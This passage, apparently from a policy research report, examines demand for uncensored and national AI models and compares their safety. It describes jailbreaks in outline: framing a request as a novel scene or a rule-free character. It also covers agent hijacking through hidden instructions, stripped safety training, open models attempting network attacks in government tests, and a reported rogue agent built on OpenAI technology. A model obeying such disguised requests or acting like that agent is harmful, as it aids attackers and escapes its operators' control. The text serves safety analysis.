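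The forum covers all open models, so these counts don't show why people choose uncensored ones in particular. One researcher did all the coding, the sample favoured threads with many comments, and a single member could contribute several remarks. Still, privacy and cost came up far more often than censorship. Someone who counsels patients may need a model that never sends the patients' words to a company, but an unaltered model running on the same computer would also meet that need.

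Some developers seem to choose an uncensored model simply because it is easy to install, and its missing safety training may not matter to them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were chatbots, but 16% were tools for processing documents, which models rarely refuse to do. One family of models powered 30% of the projects, mainly because a popular program for running models offered it by default.

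### Security work and political objections

Security researchers may want fewer refusals because they may need a working attack to test a defence, and an ordinary chatbot can't easily distinguish them from criminals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can also help to catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Experts have described these legitimate uses, but no survey shows how common they are.

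The clearest political objection comes from the developer of a program that makes uncensored models easier to produce. He complained to NPR about a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", and he fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

His view is close to the critics' case against uniform policies, but more choice within ChatGPT might not satisfy him, since OpenAI would still decide what the options were. He also produces the models, and the people who download them may not share his view, just as people who use free software often don't share its programmers' convictions.

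In Sokhansanj's tests, compliance rose least on requests for biased content, such as an argument that women are less suited to leading technology companies. This is weak evidence that the people who alter models were not motivated mainly by anger at "woke" chatbots, which might have been expected to raise compliance most on these requests. Sokhansanj suggests that they concentrate on other kinds of refusal, though refusals of biased content may also be harder to remove.

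### Crime

Evidence of criminal use is patchy. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 advertised applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The search would have missed sellers who didn't name their model.

Michigan Public reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy "Trump Tower in the U.S." The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found the message, but the member could have been boasting.

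Estimates of the criminal share depend heavily on what counts as malicious. 10a Labs used GPT-5, without human checks, to classify the GitHub projects in its sample, and 25% were classed as explicitly malicious. Two security professionals reviewed a smaller set of 229 projects for Lin and colleagues and classed 14 (6%) as malicious. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, which Lin and colleagues count as malicious even when no crime is involved. Neither figure measures how many people used the projects or what they did with them.

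### Which demand a more varied policy could reduce

People who want an erotic story about adults and people who want help with fraud may both be refused by a chatbot and download the same model with its safety training removed. A mainstream company could win back the first group by offering these stories to adults who ask for them, but it could not responsibly help with fraud to win back the second.

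| Reason for using an uncensored model | Could a more varied value policy reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Adult fiction, horror, campaign material | Yes, if a mainstream company allowed it |
| Objection to a few companies making the rules | Only if other people also wrote some of the rules |
| Privacy, cost, experimenting, convenience | No, because values are not the reason |
| Security testing and police work | Partly, if a company could verify who was asking |
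| Fraud, malware, terrorism, child sexual abuse | No |

The advertised purposes suggest that contested content accounts for more of the demand than crime does. But makers have a reason not to advertise criminal uses, and for 44% of the models they promise only general uncensored content. Some sexual content also doesn't belong in the first row. On the service with 14,000 users, some people created characters that implied child sexual abuse, although the service banned such material and had begun removing it.

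Sokhansanj suggests that models adapted to personal or community values could keep people from feeling compelled to use fully uncensored ones. That is plausible for the first row of the table, but nobody has tested it. The direct safety benefit could also be small. A person who uses an uncensored model only for romance stories causes little harm with it, even if the model would also explain fraud. The main benefit would come from keeping away people who would start with harmless requests and later make dangerous ones because the model was available. Hunter worries about one such case, in which a cheerful model encourages an isolated person's violent ideas.

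Winning back the harmless users might also lead volunteers to produce fewer uncensored models, because fewer people would request them. The busiest account that repackages these models takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. But a criminal would need only one of the existing copies, which would remain on other people's computers.

### The missing study

No study in this literature follows the same people from a refusal on a mainstream chatbot to an uncensored model. Michigan Public describes the closest case, an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended software for removing them. This is switching because of a refusal, but any responsible policy would have refused to help with scam calls.

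Researchers could measure how often this happens by recruiting ChatGPT users who agree to share their conversations and a record of the AI programs they run. They would note the subject of each refusal, then check whether users who were refused on contested subjects were more likely to start using an uncensored model than similar users who got an answer. They would also need to see what people asked the new model. Criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, and the panel would have to be very large. If one user in a thousand switched each year, a panel of 10,000 would include only about ten people who switched in a year.

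Researchers could run an easier but less direct test with existing data. Longpre and colleagues released weekly download records for the models on Hugging Face. Researchers could check whether downloads of uncensored role-play models rise after a mainstream chatbot restricts sexual content, and fall after one relaxes its rules, while downloads of hacking models stay level. This wouldn't identify individual users, but it could show whether demand responds to the contested part of a value policy.

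## Why governments build national AI models

A government that dislikes a foreign chatbot's values can fund its own model. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries met in Bangkok and adopted a declaration in favour of AI sovereignty, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. They argued that a nation must create its own models for them to reflect its "languages, cultures, and values". Most sponsors of national models complain more about weak language skills, missing local knowledge and dependence on foreign suppliers than about offensive answers. If governments are also rejecting the values of American chatbots, uniform policies may be driving away whole countries as well as individual users.

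### What a country can own

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, from chips and data centres to training data, models and applications. A state can own some of these layers and rent the others. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls this "partial sovereignty" and considers it the norm. By its figures, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, so nearly every other government has to rent something.

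A chatbot's value policy is set in its model and application. If a ministry runs an American company's model in its own data centre, the answers still follow that company's training. A government that objected only to the values could download an open-weight model and retrain it, which costs far less than buying chips and data centres. The parts of an AI system that a government pays for are therefore a clue to what it wants.

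CSET sorts governments' motives into three groups. The first is national interest, which covers security and the economy. The second is technological sovereignty, which means controlling sensitive data and relying less on foreign suppliers. The third is soft power, where the leading countries spread their values and culture through AI and others respond. Among CSET's five case studies, soft power is a primary motive for Singapore and one of three for India, but not for the United States, China or France.

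The third motive covers both language and values, which are different complaints. A farmer in West Java may want a chatbot to speak good Sundanese but have no objection to its opinions.

### Latam-GPT

When Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, launched Latam-GPT on February 10, 2026, he said, "Here we're defending our identity and our right to exist" (quoted in Rivero, 2026, *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*). His science minister, Aldo Valle, warned that a region that used only AI from elsewhere could lose part of its traditions (de Santos, 2026, *What is Latam-GPT*).

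The examples they and their colleagues gave were about what models know of Latin America. Boric contrasted the wealth of information about the siege of Calais with the little available on the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence. Álvaro Soto, director of CENIA, the Chilean AI centre that leads the project, complained that a model asked for an example to use in Latin American schools would probably talk about George Washington. Neither man objected to what chatbots refuse to do or to what they say about religion or the family. An American company could answer both complaints by adding Latin American material to its training data, without changing its value policy.

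The model itself cost very little. Rivero and de Santos both put the funding at about $550,000. De Santos reports that most of it came from CAF, a regional development bank, but Rivero reports $250,000 from CAF and $300,000 from CENIA. They also disagree about the cost of a supercomputer at a university in northern Chile, which de Santos puts at nearly $5 million and Rivero at $10 million.

To keep costs down, the developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than eight terabytes of regional text. They built the first version in Amazon's cloud. The model now runs on Microsoft's, and in October 2026 Microsoft promised $250,000 in cloud credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Latin America therefore owns the data and the additional training, while American companies supply the base model and much of the computing.

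Latam-GPT is meant for companies and public bodies to build products on, rather than for use as a chatbot, and few have done so. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), the Chilean firm Digevo planned customer-service bots for airlines and shops, and several Chilean municipalities were testing the model as a way to reduce school dropout. TeleSemana reported in October 2026 that there was still no finished application for businesses or the public. In July, the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face showed the number 891 beside the model, which normally means downloads over the past month. Few people are likely to be using it indirectly either, since nobody seems to have built a popular service on it.

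### SEA-LION

Singapore made a more direct claim about values. In December 2023, its agencies announced a two-year, S$70 million programme for national language models, writing that the region's "cultures, values and norms differ from those of Western countries", where most models originate. The announcement, A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), promised models that would understand Southeast Asian values, but its only example was a language skill, handling people who switch languages mid-conversation, as many Singaporeans do.

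AI Singapore, a national research programme, is best known for SEA-LION, a family of open models. It trained the first version from scratch, partly to avoid copyrighted text. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 13% of that version's training data was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with less than 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2, though 64% was still in English.

AI Singapore later saved money by building on other companies' models. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reported in July that it had replaced Llama with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This would be a strange choice for a government whose main aim was to escape foreign values. Carnegie had already suggested that Qwen might contain political and cultural views filtered to suit Beijing. AI Singapore may believe that its own training removes those views, or it may care more about how well the model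 handles Thai and Malay.

Other developers in the region made similar compromises. Carnegie counted 35 language models for Southeast Asia released between 2020 and 2024, most adapted from foreign models. By 2024, a quarter of the new models used Qwen. Most of the developers said they hoped to serve people whom OpenAI and Google served badly, not to rival those companies.

### What other sponsors promise

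The table covers seven more projects. The Indian and Ukrainian entries draw on CSET and on *National Large Language Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The Spanish and Serbian entries come from Kayser-Bril's *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (2026), and the Malaysian entry comes from Fulcrum.

| Project | Date and money | What the sponsors emphasize |
|---|---|---|
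| India's IndiaAI Mission | Approved in March 2024, about $1.25 billion over five years | Computing power, data, start-ups, "tech sovereignty" |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Released in September 2025 | Openness, many languages, respect for copyright and privacy law |
| Ukraine's national model | In development in early 2026 | Ukrainian language and culture, data kept in the country, support for military technology |
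| Spain's language plan | Started in 2022, €1 billion over five years | AI in Spanish and the country's other languages, with Latin America as a market |
| Serbia's national model | Announced in January 2026 | "State sovereignty" |
| Malaysia's ILMU | Launched in August 2025 | Training from scratch on local data, kept in the country |
| Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat | Launched in August 2025 | Arabic dialects, Islamic culture and values |

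Only the Saudi sponsors make values a main selling point. India's mission is the largest of the national AI programmes in the table, but much of it concerns chips and computing time, and CSET notes that India still relies heavily on American cloud companies and Nvidia's chips. Spain's plan is harder to explain as cultural self-defence, because Kayser-Bril describes it as an explicit attempt to dominate AI services in Latin America. A Chilean who wants independence from foreign models might have to worry about Spanish models as well as American ones.

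Apertus is the most interesting national model for the study of value policies, though its sponsors seldom promote it that way. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch and published its training data. They also wrote a public charter for contested questions, based on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to train the model's answers. The charter is a national value policy, but it is also uniform because it applies to all users, and someone in Jakarta could find it just as foreign as OpenAI's rules.

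### Poor service or unwelcome values

One can tell the two complaints apart by asking whether the objection would disappear if the foreign chatbot used the language perfectly and answered questions about the country accurately.

Chatbots' translation failures gave developers a reason to start building national models. Carnegie describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to translate 30 sentences in each direction between English and Indonesian, and between English and Sundanese, which tens of millions of people speak. ChatGPT got 28 right from Indonesian into English, 19 from English into Indonesian, and none from English into Sundanese. Brookings gives the example of a Haitian Creole translation in which ChatGPT invented a word for "asylum", a mistake that could seriously harm a refugee. Newer models may well do better.

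Businesses can share this motive. The Indonesian technology company GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages in October 2026, according to *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* (Yeo, 2026). A company with customers all over Indonesia has a commercial use for such a model, regardless of its view of ChatGPT's politics.

Some complaints would remain even if a chatbot were perfectly fluent in the local language. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in the Taipei Times that ChatGPT called the water between Korea and Japan the "Sea of Japan", while the South Korean government prefers "East Sea". A company could give Koreans one name and Japanese people the other, use both names everywhere, or use one name everywhere and offend one side.

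The strongest official reaction to a foreign chatbot's value policy came from Southeast Asia, where the objection was that the chatbot had too few restrictions. In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature that let users create sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks, after judging the company's first remedies inadequate, and lifted the bans after it restricted image generation further. Fulcrum treats the episode as a reason for countries to want their own models, but the episode also shows that three governments could get a foreign company to change its policy without building their own.

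This is the reverse of the backlash that critics predict: a loose policy angered three governments, and a stricter one brought them back.

### Pride, chip sales and training engineers

Thorbecke thinks most countries that try to build their own large models will waste their money. A competitive model needs billions of dollars, scarce chips and engineers that few countries have. She expects South Korea's effort, a state-backed contest among five companies, to bring a "largely symbolic payoff". She quotes James Landay of Stanford, who said Nvidia came up with the term "sovereign AI", possibly to sell more chips. Bloomberg's analysts expected large orders from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to help Nvidia make up for lost sales in China. Thorbecke would rather governments ran foreign models on local machines and built tools for hospitals or banks on top of them.

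Her criticism applies much more to the expensive projects than to the cheap ones. Latam-GPT's model cost about as much as a house in an expensive city, and it was built on another developer's model, which is part of what she recommends. At that price, waste is a smaller concern than whether anyone will use it. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told reporters that Latam-GPT had no chance of competing with the global models.

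The sponsors mostly reply that they aren't trying to compete. Soto compared Latin American researchers without a model of their own to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but have no scanner. Rivero, who is sceptical about the market, thinks this is the project's best justification. It has trained hundreds of engineers and connected researchers in 15 countries, and commercial companies might never pay for tools in indigenous languages. But he also recalls that South American governments announced a fibre-optic network in 2009 to reduce their dependence on the United States, and never built it.

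Another reply is that the market leaves small countries no choice. Badral Sanlig founded the Mongolian company Egune AI because foreign chatbots struggled with his language. "Nobody helps us, because our market is too small", he told Thorbecke. Egune's first model, from 2023, wrote good Mongolian poetry but had almost no other knowledge.

National pride is hard to separate from objections to foreign values, since politicians who want a prestigious project can use either to justify it. But a change that satisfies one motive may not satisfy the other. If OpenAI let Chileans choose how ChatGPT talks about religion or politics, someone who objected to its values might be satisfied, but a president who wanted Latin America to have built something itself would not.

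### Protecting a culture and protecting a government

When officials say a model should respect national values, they may mean the population's beliefs or the interests of the people in power. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might encourage people to overthrow the state. That ban protects the government regardless of what Chinese people believe about family or respect for elders.

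Russia's leaders describe the issue in terms of culture. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western search engines and AI models often ignore or even "cancel" Russian culture. The state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex both run Russian chatbots. A Russian model could address Putin's complaint by covering Tchaikovsky well, but it could also refuse to discuss the war in Ukraine, which would not address the complaint as he stated it.

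Governments used language policy for control long before chatbots existed. In the mid-1930s, the Soviet government required every language in the country to use the Cyrillic alphabet because it saw other scripts as seditious. Kayser-Bril draws a parallel with the Roma today, some of whom fear that a model fluent in Romani would make it easier for police to eavesdrop on them. A foreign chatbot's poor grasp of a minority language can therefore protect speakers who distrust the state.

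A democracy can have mixed motives too. Spain's plan supports Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan, which many speakers of those languages will welcome. Kayser-Bril suggests it may also help the central government outdo regional governments that want independence.

### Twenty Chinese users

In early 2025, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang asked 20 regular AI users in Shanghai how they chose between Chinese and American chatbots. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese products such as Doubao and DeepSeek (*Which AI do you trust?*, Melbourne Asia Review).

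Few users gave technical reasons for choosing Doubao. An office worker in her thirties said it seemed to respect where she came from. She also wanted her data to stay in China, because if it leaked in the United States she wouldn't know whom to call. A teacher in her forties compared choosing Doubao to "supporting our own team". These answers support the idea that people want an AI that shares their background, though the office worker would still worry about her data even if ChatGPT had perfectly Chinese values.

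Some users trusted ChatGPT more than Chinese chatbots on subjects involving the Chinese authorities. A graduate student normally used DeepSeek but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the government wouldn't find out. When a lawyer asked about the government's shortcomings, Chinese chatbots gave him ready-made replies that named no real flaws, while ChatGPT gave him specific criticisms. Another student felt that Chinese AI was closer to his culture but sometimes hid things.

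Qu and Wang conclude that people judge a chatbot by who controls it and their data, and by how frank it is. A Chinese model can do well on control and badly on frankness. As critics of uniform policies predict, these users notice a restrictive policy, trust the chatbot less on the subjects it affects, and take those questions elsewhere. But here the restrictive policy is a national one, and they take their questions to an American chatbot with a uniform policy for the world.

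Twenty volunteers from one rich city can't represent China, and some may have been reluctant to criticize the authorities to a stranger. The interviews also began in the month when a new DeepSeek model impressed the world, so national pride was probably high. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so using it there takes extra effort. Without that obstacle, more people might use both.

### The Public First poll

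A much larger survey found a similar preference for domestic AI. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of over 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, Vietnam, Brazil, Poland and the United States (GZERO Media, 2026). People trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan and then the United States, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

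*China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, published by Flanders-China, reports net trust in foreign models, which is the percentage of people who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8. Public First, which ran the poll, did not survey people in China.

These rankings probably don't reflect people's experience of chatbots' values. Few people outside Japan have used a Japanese chatbot, so Japan's top score among foreign countries must come mainly from its reputation. Nigerian and Mexican respondents have probably never used a chatbot from their own country either, so their domestic scores could reflect trust in their compatriots or an imagined product better than any that exists. The answers to Public First's question are good evidence that people like the idea of domestic AI, but much weaker evidence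 that they would prefer the actual products.

People show some of the same loyalty to their own country when it comes to regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on surveys in 25 countries, reports that more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. In the typical country, 37% trusted the United States to do it well and 27% trusted China, according to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Trusting the government that oversees a chatbot is different from trusting the chatbot's answers, but the government may matter more to people worried about where their data goes. Over three quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country.

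In Britain, values seem to be part of the demand for a national AI model. *UK AI Compass*, a study of British public opinion, reports that people are wary of a few Silicon Valley companies shaping the country's future according to their own values. It adds that "a British logo on the same model isn't enough", because people care about who decides which values go in and whether the public has a say. The same objection could apply to the many governments that put a national name on a retrained Llama or Qwen.

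### Distrust without departure

Public First also found that distrust can have little effect on behaviour. Among non-Americans, 19% said they didn't trust American models. Most people who distrusted those models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If that holds outside the United States, fewer than one in ten people there distrust American models and use none of the three. Some of those people will never have used a chatbot, so even fewer have stopped using American models because of distrust.

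Trust in the American products may even be growing. For *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), Morning Consult asked people in over 40 countries whether they trusted particular brands "to do the right thing". Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini was rising in nearly every market and was high in Africa, Asia and South America, which are among the regions where governments talk most about sovereignty.

Data on the use of national models are scarce, which is a reason to doubt that many people have switched. Egune had about 20,000 daily users in 2025. Thorbecke compares this with ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, but Mongolia has only about 3.5 million people. Relative to population, the gap is much smaller, with about 0.6% of Mongolians using Egune on a given day and about 9% of the world's population using ChatGPT in a given week.

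ChatGPT was the top AI platform among Singapore start-ups in the 2026 financial year, with 2,377 paying clients (Cher, 2026, *Singapore startups double down on AI usage, running multiple platforms*). Such a ranking can't compare SEA-LION fairly, because it is free and developers build it into other products. Its largest effect may be indirect. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is built on it, and that project is working with the government on a platform for public services. People who renew a permit on such a platform will be using a national model without having chosen it over ChatGPT.

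China is the only country discussed here where domestic chatbots clearly dominate, and its government keeps out the main American ones. Chinese users may be sincerely loyal to domestic chatbots, as the Shanghai interviews suggest, but the chatbots' market share doesn't prove it.

### How much of this is a reaction to foreign values

The case for calling national models a backlash rests mainly on officials' statements. The Bangkok declaration, Singapore's announcement and Boric's speech all present foreign models as a threat to something local, and some explicitly mention values. But officials rarely name a particular answer or refusal they want changed. American politicians who complain about "woke" AI are much more specific. When foreign governments did object to a particular policy, as with Grok, they wanted more restrictions and got them.

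Governments' spending suggests that they have motives other than values. A country worried mainly about values would put most of its effort into the last stage of training, where a model learns how to answer contested questions. Switzerland did some of this with its charter. Singapore and the Latin American countries put more effort into collecting text in their own languages, and India and the Gulf states have spent heavily on computing power. Local text may also shift a model's values, but changing how a chatbot answers contested questions does not require a billion dollars of chips.

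More flexible chatbots would therefore remove only part of the demand for national ones. If American companies adapted their products to each country's norms, Singapore might feel less need to correct for Western values. Ukraine would still want to keep its military data inside the country, and Chile would still want engineers who know how to train a model. Kayser-Bril points out that investment in national languages began long before the current excitement about AI. Slovakia has been paying for a digital collection of Slovak texts since 2002, twenty years before ChatGPT was released.

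## Whether rival and national models are less safe

People who give up a chatbot over its values increase risk only if they move to something less safe. In tests, some Chinese and national models have been much easier to misuse than leading American ones. Grok has also caused harm that most of its rivals' rules would have prevented. But a model can do badly on one part of safety and well on another.

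### Six kinds of safety

| Kind of safety | What a tester would check |
|---|---|
| Help with serious harm | Whether the model assists someone who openly asks for a weapon, malware or a fraud |
| Resistance to misuse | Whether it still refuses when the person disguises the request |
| Truthfulness | How many of its factual statements are false |
| State censorship | Whether it withholds or distorts facts that a government dislikes |
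| Protection of minors | Whether it refuses to sexualize children, and takes more care with young users |
| Published testing | Whether the developer released safety results, and how soon |

Engineers call a disguised request a jailbreak. The user might present a question about explosives as a scene in a novel, or tell the model to play a character with no rules.

The first two kinds also depend on what the model can do. A model that agrees to write malware but can't produce any that works may be less dangerous than an expert model that refuses nine out of ten such requests.

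### Moving between large companies

Most people who leave ChatGPT probably switch to another large company's chatbot, but safeguards differ even among these. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how well 54 models resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

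Someone who left ChatGPT for Gemini because it seemed more neutral might therefore end up with a model about four times as easy to break, though the companies' apps may add filters. Under the break-even formula with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, strictness would backfire only if more than a third of users left for an alternative four times as harmful as the strict policy.

A persistent attacker makes the difference smaller. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

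1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After 50 attempts, this is about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon, less than a twofold difference. But a company that runs its own chatbot can suspend an account long before the fiftieth attempt, which isn't possible when someone has downloaded the model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which appears to describe the same tracker, reports that open-weight models did worst when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

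### Ten models and six cultures

The main study of national models comes from Seoul National University. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on cultural knowledge and safety, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 for comparison with models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden.

For the knowledge test, the researchers collected between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, mostly from citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. One asked which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty. For the safety test, they wrote ten harmful requests and put each into 75 jailbreak templates, for 750 attempts per model.

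| Model and developer's country | Language | Correct answers | GPT-4o's correct answers | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, China | Chinese | 85% | 82% | 61% |
| Mistral-123B, France | French | 95% | 98% | 57% |
| HyperClovaX, South Korea | Korean | 72% | 88% | Not reported |
| Exaone 3, South Korea | Korean | 45% | 88% | 37% |
| Typhoon, Thailand | Thai | 46% | 73% | 34% |
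| Nordic-Llama3, Sweden | Norwegian | 61% | 95% | 71% |

Only the Chinese model scored higher than GPT-4o on knowledge of its own country. Part of the gap is due to size, since the last three models in the table are small enough to run on a good home computer. The Swedish model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tested it in Norwegian.

Size can't explain the comparison with Llama 3, because the Thai and Swedish developers both started from its small version and trained it further on local text. Without that training, the small version scored 47% in Thai and 62% in Norwegian, slightly better than the models adapted from it. The extra training did improve the writing in Thai. Native speakers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated Typhoon's fluency 3 out of 5 and Llama's 1.

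The national models did better on some tasks than on others. When asked to continue a classic Korean novel, HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3. But HyperClovaX scored lower than GPT-4o on questions about Korean customs. Chae and colleagues had only 15 raters for all six languages, so small differences mean little.

### What local training did to the safeguards

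The same small Llama model gave harmful replies to 16% of the jailbreaks, compared with 34% for Typhoon and 71% for the Swedish model. When the ten requests were not disguised, the Swedish model complied with five and Llama refused them all. Further training can weaken refusals because it changes the parameters that refusals depend on and may include few new examples of refusing. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either adapted model.

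National origin doesn't determine the result, though. Exaone and the smaller Qwen model resisted far more jailbreaks than the Swedish model did, and the large Qwen model did nearly twice as badly as the small one. The researchers reported no jailbreak results for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the study how much risk a person adds by leaving ChatGPT. They used only one attack method, and all the models are now old.

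The ten requests also mix severe harms with contested subjects. One was for a remotely detonated device, and another was for an argument that colonialism was a positive force in history. Writing that argument would have counted as a failure, even though it might be useful to a debating student.

The findings weaken the case for national models as a source of variety. A Thai user who left ChatGPT for Typhoon for a better cultural fit would have got a chatbot that knew less about Thailand and probably had weaker safeguards. However, the tests measured knowledge, fluency and manners, not whether a model answers questions about divorce or religion as Thai people would want. A model could do that well even if it failed a history exam.

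### Chinese models and cyberattacks

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking and to hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions take over an agent.

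In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack a network or build exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in software.

K3 would attempt cyberattacks but was less skilled at them than its American rivals. In tests on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole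 attack in one of ten attempts, even though the network had no defenders and the designers had deliberately left a way in.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results therefore compare what K3 does for any user with what the American models could do if they never refused. An ordinary criminal may get more help from K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

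The difference in skill also gives only temporary protection. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading models when tested in April. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as today's best American models within a year, probably with weaker safeguards.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot tried to reduce this danger in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used to train the model, while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

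*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to find and exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

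The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the other improvements had raised it by 57, so K3.1 Pro is a much better hacking tool than the model it replaced. Without the cuts, though, it would have outperformed DeepSeek's open model on this test.

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model is a better safeguard than training it to refuse, because users can cheaply strip out refusals. To restore the knowledge, they would have to collect hacking data and retrain a model with about three trillion parameters, which few individuals could afford. But much of the skill needed to attack software is general programming skill, which Moonshot left in the model.

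The decision also counts against the idea that companies outside the American mainstream compete by dropping safeguards. Moonshot gave up some performance in an area where customers have legitimate uses. The Chinese government may have influenced the choice, since it had proposed export controls on AI for generating malware a week earlier. In the same release, false claims on Moonshot's stress test fell to 8.3%, from 23.4% for K3.

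### A Chinese model used for defence

In July 2026, a safeguard against severe harm led Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to turn to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Hugging Face used it to analyse data while dealing with a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The incident led to fears that American limits on cybersecurity work would push customers towards Chinese rivals.

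This is a real case of switching because of a restriction, but the restriction had nothing to do with politics or taste. Switching to the less restricted model also helped contain an attack, so it reduced harm in this case. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the case to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer. One incident can't establish that in general, because a model that helps every defender also helps attackers.

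### Political censorship

Chinese models have often withheld information on subjects sensitive to Beijing. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts, according to IANS's *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen gave no information about Tiananmen Square.

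How heavily a model is censored can depend greatly on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American who switched to this model would therefore encounter much less censorship than someone using it in Chinese.

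In the most detailed recent study, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, an American testing company. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the Chinese government's positions instead. Such answers may mislead people more than refusals do, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

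The models also criticized Beijing at times. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented. Chinese models were generally more pro-China than American ones, but the two groups overlapped. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, ranked as more pro-China than the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro. DeepSeek R1 ranked as the most pro-China and Grok 4.7 as the least.

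Ozerov found that Chinese models usually became less pro-China when they worked as coding agents or when hidden instructions placed them at an American company. Some developers had retrained Qwen to reduce its pro-China lean, but the lean could still reappear. This is relevant to national models built on Qwen, such as Singapore's SEA-LION.

### Grok's two scandals

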